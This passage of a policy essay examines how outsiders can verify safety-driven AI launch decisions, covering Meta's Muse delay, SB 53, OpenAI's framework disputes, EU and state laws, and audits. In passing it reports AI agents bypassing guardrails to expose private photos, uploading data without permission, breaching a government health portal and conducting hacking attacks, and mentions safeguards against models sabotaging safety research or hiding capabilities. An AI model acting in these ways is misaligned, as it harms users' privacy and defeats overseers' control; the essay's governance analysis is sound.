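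By June, internal documents scheduled a broader American launch for July, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month*. In August, The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* cited documents that put the launch weeks away. Muse was more than four months late by an April plan, 39 to 69 days late by the July plan, and early by an end-of-year plan.

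The public learned of all these leaked plans through one news site, The Information. The other outlets summarised its reporting, so their agreement on a detail doesn't confirm it. The plans also give dates but no reasons, so even if they are accurate, they can't show that security caused the delay.

Meta had other reasons to wait. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, Meta was still working in May on the agent's memory, how much information the agent could handle at once, and its ability to decide when to act without instructions. Meta was training the agent on Anthropic's Claude models and expected to switch to Muse Spark for the launch.

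In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which focused on autonomous coding and controlling a desktop computer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Reportedly Set To Roll Out ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform*. Muse works on a virtual computer, so Meta may have wanted that version before launching Muse, regardless of what its security staff thought. Shah listed model performance among the minimum requirements that Muse had to meet, along with safety, security and privacy.

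Employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. In internal posts that Reuters saw, they wrote that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and that an agent had bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. The agent may have been much worse in April, and Shah conceded that nobody could rule out mistakes. But if Meta launched with such faults unresolved, security was probably not the only reason for the launch date.

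Neither Zuckerberg nor Shah named a person or team that had objected. Meta probably spent extra months partly on security, but there is no public evidence that its safety staff made it do so.

### Refusals that leave no trace

All three cases involve launches that were already scheduled. Suppose Brackwater's head of safety learns in February that engineers want the new model to read customers' emails. She objects, and they drop the idea that afternoon. The launch date doesn't change, no customer complains, and the engineers may have forgotten about it by June. If she had objected in May, Brackwater would have had to explain the delay to forty customers.

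A late objection therefore leaves better evidence than an early one, even though the early one may prevent more harm at less cost. Suppose Brackwater's reviewers stop 20 plans in a year, 16 of them before anyone has set a launch date. The other four become delays, and the company announces two of them. Tarn's reviewers first see each product a week before launch, and they stop six plans, all already scheduled. If Tarn also announces half of its delays, outsiders hear of three, and a ranking by known delays would put Tarn first even though Brackwater's reviewers stopped more plans.

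Brackwater could fix this by recording early objections as they happen, with the date, the plan and what the engineers did next. The reviewers could also use this log to show a sceptical chief executive what they had achieved without delaying anything.

### Reasons to announce caution

A company can gain a good deal by attributing a delay to safety, because caution suggests that the company can be trusted, while an unfinished product is embarrassing. Zuckerberg wrote that trust and alignment would soon "differentiate agents and models", which makes a cautious delay a selling point. He also argued that each company can go at a safe pace without waiting for the others to agree.

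OpenAI has drawn the opposite lesson from its own caution. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it supported its proposal for shared standards by citing the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause, the Free Press Journal reported. Both companies may be telling the truth about their delays and the setbacks that followed, but each account also helps the company promote a policy.

A company's announcement that it has delayed or cancelled a launch is more convincing if it comes while the company is still losing sales. OpenAI disclosed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra before the month when it had planned to start selling the model. Zuckerberg wrote about Muse's delay a week after the product went on sale, when Meta had nothing to lose by saying so. A company can also announce what it must fix before launching, so that outsiders can later check whether it did.

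### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy about delays is legitimate. Kolter cited confidentiality when O'Brien asked him about halted releases in 2025. Directors may speak more frankly if they don't expect their words to be published. If Brackwater delays a model because customers can trick it into writing attack code, a full explanation before the flaw is fixed would show other people how to do the same.

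A delay may also involve another organisation's confidential information. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October 2026 that the company lets organisations affected by its incidents decide whether it names them. If it doesn't name them, it publishes a general account of what it found and did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A hospital whose records an AI agent had reached might reasonably want to fix the weakness before it became public.

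OpenAI could describe delayed launches in the same general way. After releasing a model, it could publish the original date, the length of the delay, who asked for it and the general type of danger, without explaining how to exploit a flaw. That would answer most of the questions about Kolter's two requests. Competitors might learn something about OpenAI's schedule, but much less than they could have learned from the same details before the launch.

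Companies may also keep quiet for longer than they need to. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Lehane accepted that OpenAI should have reported it much faster. The company was searching through 50 petabytes of data, which partly excuses the delay but doesn't explain the weeks between finding the breach and reporting it.

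### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have graded AI developers on how they govern themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, graded published rules. Such a grade can help establish who has the power to stop a launch, but not whether anyone has used that power. A company with excellent rules could score well in a year when it ignored them.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain used public information to check OpenAI against 20 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", often because it had found no sign of a breach. The remaining seven were doubtful, only partly met or not yet due. This method favours a company that discloses little, since a commitment with an undisclosed breach can still be rated "presumed compliant".

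The coalition rated the committee's power to halt releases "compliant" based only on Kolter's testimony. It gave the contract behind that power, which it hadn't seen, the lower rating of "presumed compliant".

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in November, grades OpenAI's first year under the California agreement. Both scorecards cover a single developer, and neither compares planned launch dates with actual ones.

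An index of launch decisions would have to start from planned launches, because a list of releases would leave out the models that a company quietly abandoned, including any that its safety team stopped. Each developer could give an independent body its intended launch dates in advance and report every objection as it arose. The body could publish totals a year later.

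## Laws, audits and protections that create a record

Nobody keeps a list of planned launches, but some laws already require developers to record some of their decisions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety rules and a report on each new model. Developers that sign a European code of practice must tell regulators how they decided to go ahead. Neither text expressly requires developers to record objections from their own reviewers.

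### What SB 53 puts on paper

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires four main kinds of document from those developers.

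| Document | When it is due | Who can read it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Everyone | The decision on any particular launch |
| Transparency report | Before or at launch | Everyone, apart from redactions | Cancelled models; who decided; who objected |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services | Decisions about launches |
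| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials or another suitable authority | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |

The transparency report is the most useful of these to an outsider. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. But if Brackwater were large enough to be covered, and its chief executive launched on time after its head of safety asked for six more weeks, the report could describe the tests and the filter accurately without mentioning her memo. If he cancelled the launch instead, Brackwater wouldn't have to publish a report.

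The May trial with forty customers might not need a report either. Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer's own framework also sets out how it decides whether a modified model is different enough to need a new report.

SB 53 restrains launches indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that has promised not to launch a model with unacceptable risks breaks the law if it launches one. The law doesn't itself forbid any release, however dangerous the model, or require companies to record internal objections. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Every company that can face this penalty has annual revenue of at least $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so a violation costs less than an average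 day's revenue, though the bad publicity might cost more.

The law probably does more to make company statements trustworthy. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Inventing a story about a safety team that held back a dangerous model could therefore be unlawful. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so investigators could ask for it later.

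The attack on Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and disasters, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. That would produce more evidence about what models did before launch, but not about who wanted to stop their launch.

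### What a whistleblower can put on record

A safety reviewer can create a record by reporting a concern. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

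Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with their officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a record of an internal objection. If Brackwater's head of safety reported her concern on 20 May, the directors would have to see it even if the chief executive objected, but they might not see it until August, when the model had been on sale for two months.

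If a company punishes a covered employee, she only has to show that her protected report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

These protections are narrow. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who thought ChatGPT's adult mode would harm teenagers could hardly have met that test, although other Californian law might protect her. The protections also don't cover warnings to reporters or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says he was fired over his contacts with METR. A researcher in that position couldn't rely on this part of SB 53 to protect those conversations, but it might protect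 him if he gave his manager the same warning.

The public will see little of what employees report, because SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The totals might show that safety staff at AI companies are worried, but they won't identify the launch that prompted a report.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

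The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach its High risk level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore the law.

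The critics relied on the Preparedness Framework's rule that a model with High cybersecurity risk needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying the model.

OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

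The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure the new one fell short on autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, of Encode AI, didn't think the rule was unclear.

The critics' reading is more natural because the framework ties the safeguards to the cybersecurity rating. But the framework requires the safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, so the most important evidence would be how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and under what controls. The safety report couldn't establish when OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule. If a memo from the previous autumn already mentioned long-range autonomy, the company was applying a settled interpretation. The critics would have a much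 better case if OpenAI first came up with that interpretation a week before launch. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to write or publish such a memo.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by late November.

The dispute still produced some evidence. Outsiders could compare the framework with the safety report because both were public, and OpenAI responded by disclosing that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed its finding. That is more than the public usually learns about the group's part in a launch, though it is not known whether any member disagreed.

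### Why the enforceable text promises less

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI can therefore be penalized for violating the new framework, but it is much less clear that it can still be penalized for violating the Preparedness Framework.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" and lists several commitments that it lacks. The texts support most of this complaint:

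- The new framework lacks the rule that halts development at the Critical level. It describes a similar top level of danger, but says only that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable.
- The old framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers in some circumstances. Under the new one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input. The difference is real but modest, because the earlier commitment applied only when OpenAI thought deeper testing was warranted and feasible.
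- The new framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging thresholds and safeguards. It mentions the group's recommendations mainly as something that informs OpenAI's reasoning, and refers readers to the old framework for details of who decides.
- The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

The new framework goes further in other respects. It counts an incident that kills more than 50 people as severe harm, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is in the thousands. It also covers the use of AI to manipulate elections or public opinion, although OpenAI calls its work on this exploratory. The Safety and Security Committee oversees material changes to the framework, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons.

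OpenAI maintains that its practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. If so, it is free to promise less in the document it can be fined for violating, and its lawyers would probably advise it to. Critics worry that the company could later drop the stronger commitments without penalty. Even then, SB 53 offers some protection, because OpenAI might be making a misleading statement if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

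The change would matter in another case like GPT-5.3-Codex. The new framework's cybersecurity levels do not require specific safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, so critics would have to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

But one promise in the new framework could help an investigator. OpenAI says it will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It is supposed to take account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, "as available and appropriate", so if the group had advised against a launch, its advice ought to appear in this document. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the document, but SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so failing to write it could be a violation.

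### Getting the documents through a lawsuit

Governments can demand documents that go beyond the published reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. His complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports. No court has yet tested the allegations.

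By the attorney general's account, he had seen few internal records after about six weeks, even though he had the power to compel evidence. A lawsuit gives him more ways to get them, including sworn testimony like Kolter's.

The case is about the attack on Hugging Face and how OpenAI tested its models, not about a launch. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter, because California can use its unfair competition law against a business that has broken another statute. The two older laws let the state ask for more than a fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change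 its practices and give up any profits from them.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware). If the court agrees, it will impose a restriction that SB 53 doesn't contain.

### The European code

The European Union asks for a fuller account of the launch decision. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models.

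Under that chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. In the report, the developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The code doesn't specifically require the developer to disclose who inside the company disagreed. A developer could probably write that its executives approved the launch after considering advice from safety staff, without adding that the staff advised waiting. The chapter does list the ability of staff to challenge decisions about risk as one sign of a healthy company.

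The AI Office sees the full report, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its general rules under the code.

Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Each developer judges this for itself and doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about eleven days' sales, while the fine for a single violation in California is less than one day's.

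The Commission's power to withdraw a model is closer to a veto than anything in SB 53, although the Commission would usually use it after launch. Its power to demand documents may be more useful to anyone studying a particular decision. If the Commission asked for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-6.1 Astra, it might learn who had stopped the launch, but confidentiality rules could keep that information from everyone else.

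European whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August. Unlike SB 53, they can protect someone who goes to the press, for example when official channels fail to act.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court or the attorney general could have disputed a company's decision to launch, and the company would have wanted good records to defend itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended law dropped the ban.

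The version of New York's RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 largely follows California's SB 53, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on models when they release them. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the law mainly produces records of tests and safeguards, not of disagreements among staff.

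Illinois will require yearly independent audits of developers from 2028. An auditor with access to internal files could have settled much of the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex by establishing when OpenAI adopted its interpretation and what safeguards it was using at the time.

A compliance audit, however, measures a company only against its own rules. Suppose Brackwater's framework lets the chief executive overrule the head of safety if he writes down his reasons. An auditor who finds her objection and his reasons in the file may conclude that Brackwater followed its rules, and have no cause to report the dispute. If the framework instead required her approval for a launch, the same file would show a violation. The audit can also come too late to affect a launch. If Brackwater releases a model in June, the auditor might not review it until the following spring, when customers may already have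 moved to its successor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see a dispute while it is happening. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI. OpenAI has since arranged its first embedded assessments, but Anthropic's progress is less clear.

Apollo Research's team at OpenAI will leave after four months, so it will miss the debate over any model considered for release after that. Its assignment is to study the models, not to check whether management followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though it might hear about a rejected recommendation.

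OpenAI could also end the programme without breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, which California enforces, because the framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI could make the promise firmer by adding it to the framework, since removing it later would require a public explanation within 30 days.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The signatories described it as a statement of principles under which the companies would voluntarily adopt "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

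The board committees and auditors described in the accord could produce good records, because a committee normally keeps minutes and an auditor could compare them with what the company told the public. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that kept no minutes or chose an undemanding auditor would risk only embarrassment. OpenAI already has a board committee that can halt a release, and could cite it as compliance without changing anything. It is unclear which of the companies have appointed an auditor or set up a new committee since signing.

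The accord may matter more if it replaces state law. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into a federal framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That could preserve the public reports and the audits. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with only voluntary principles, American developers could again choose which launches to explain.
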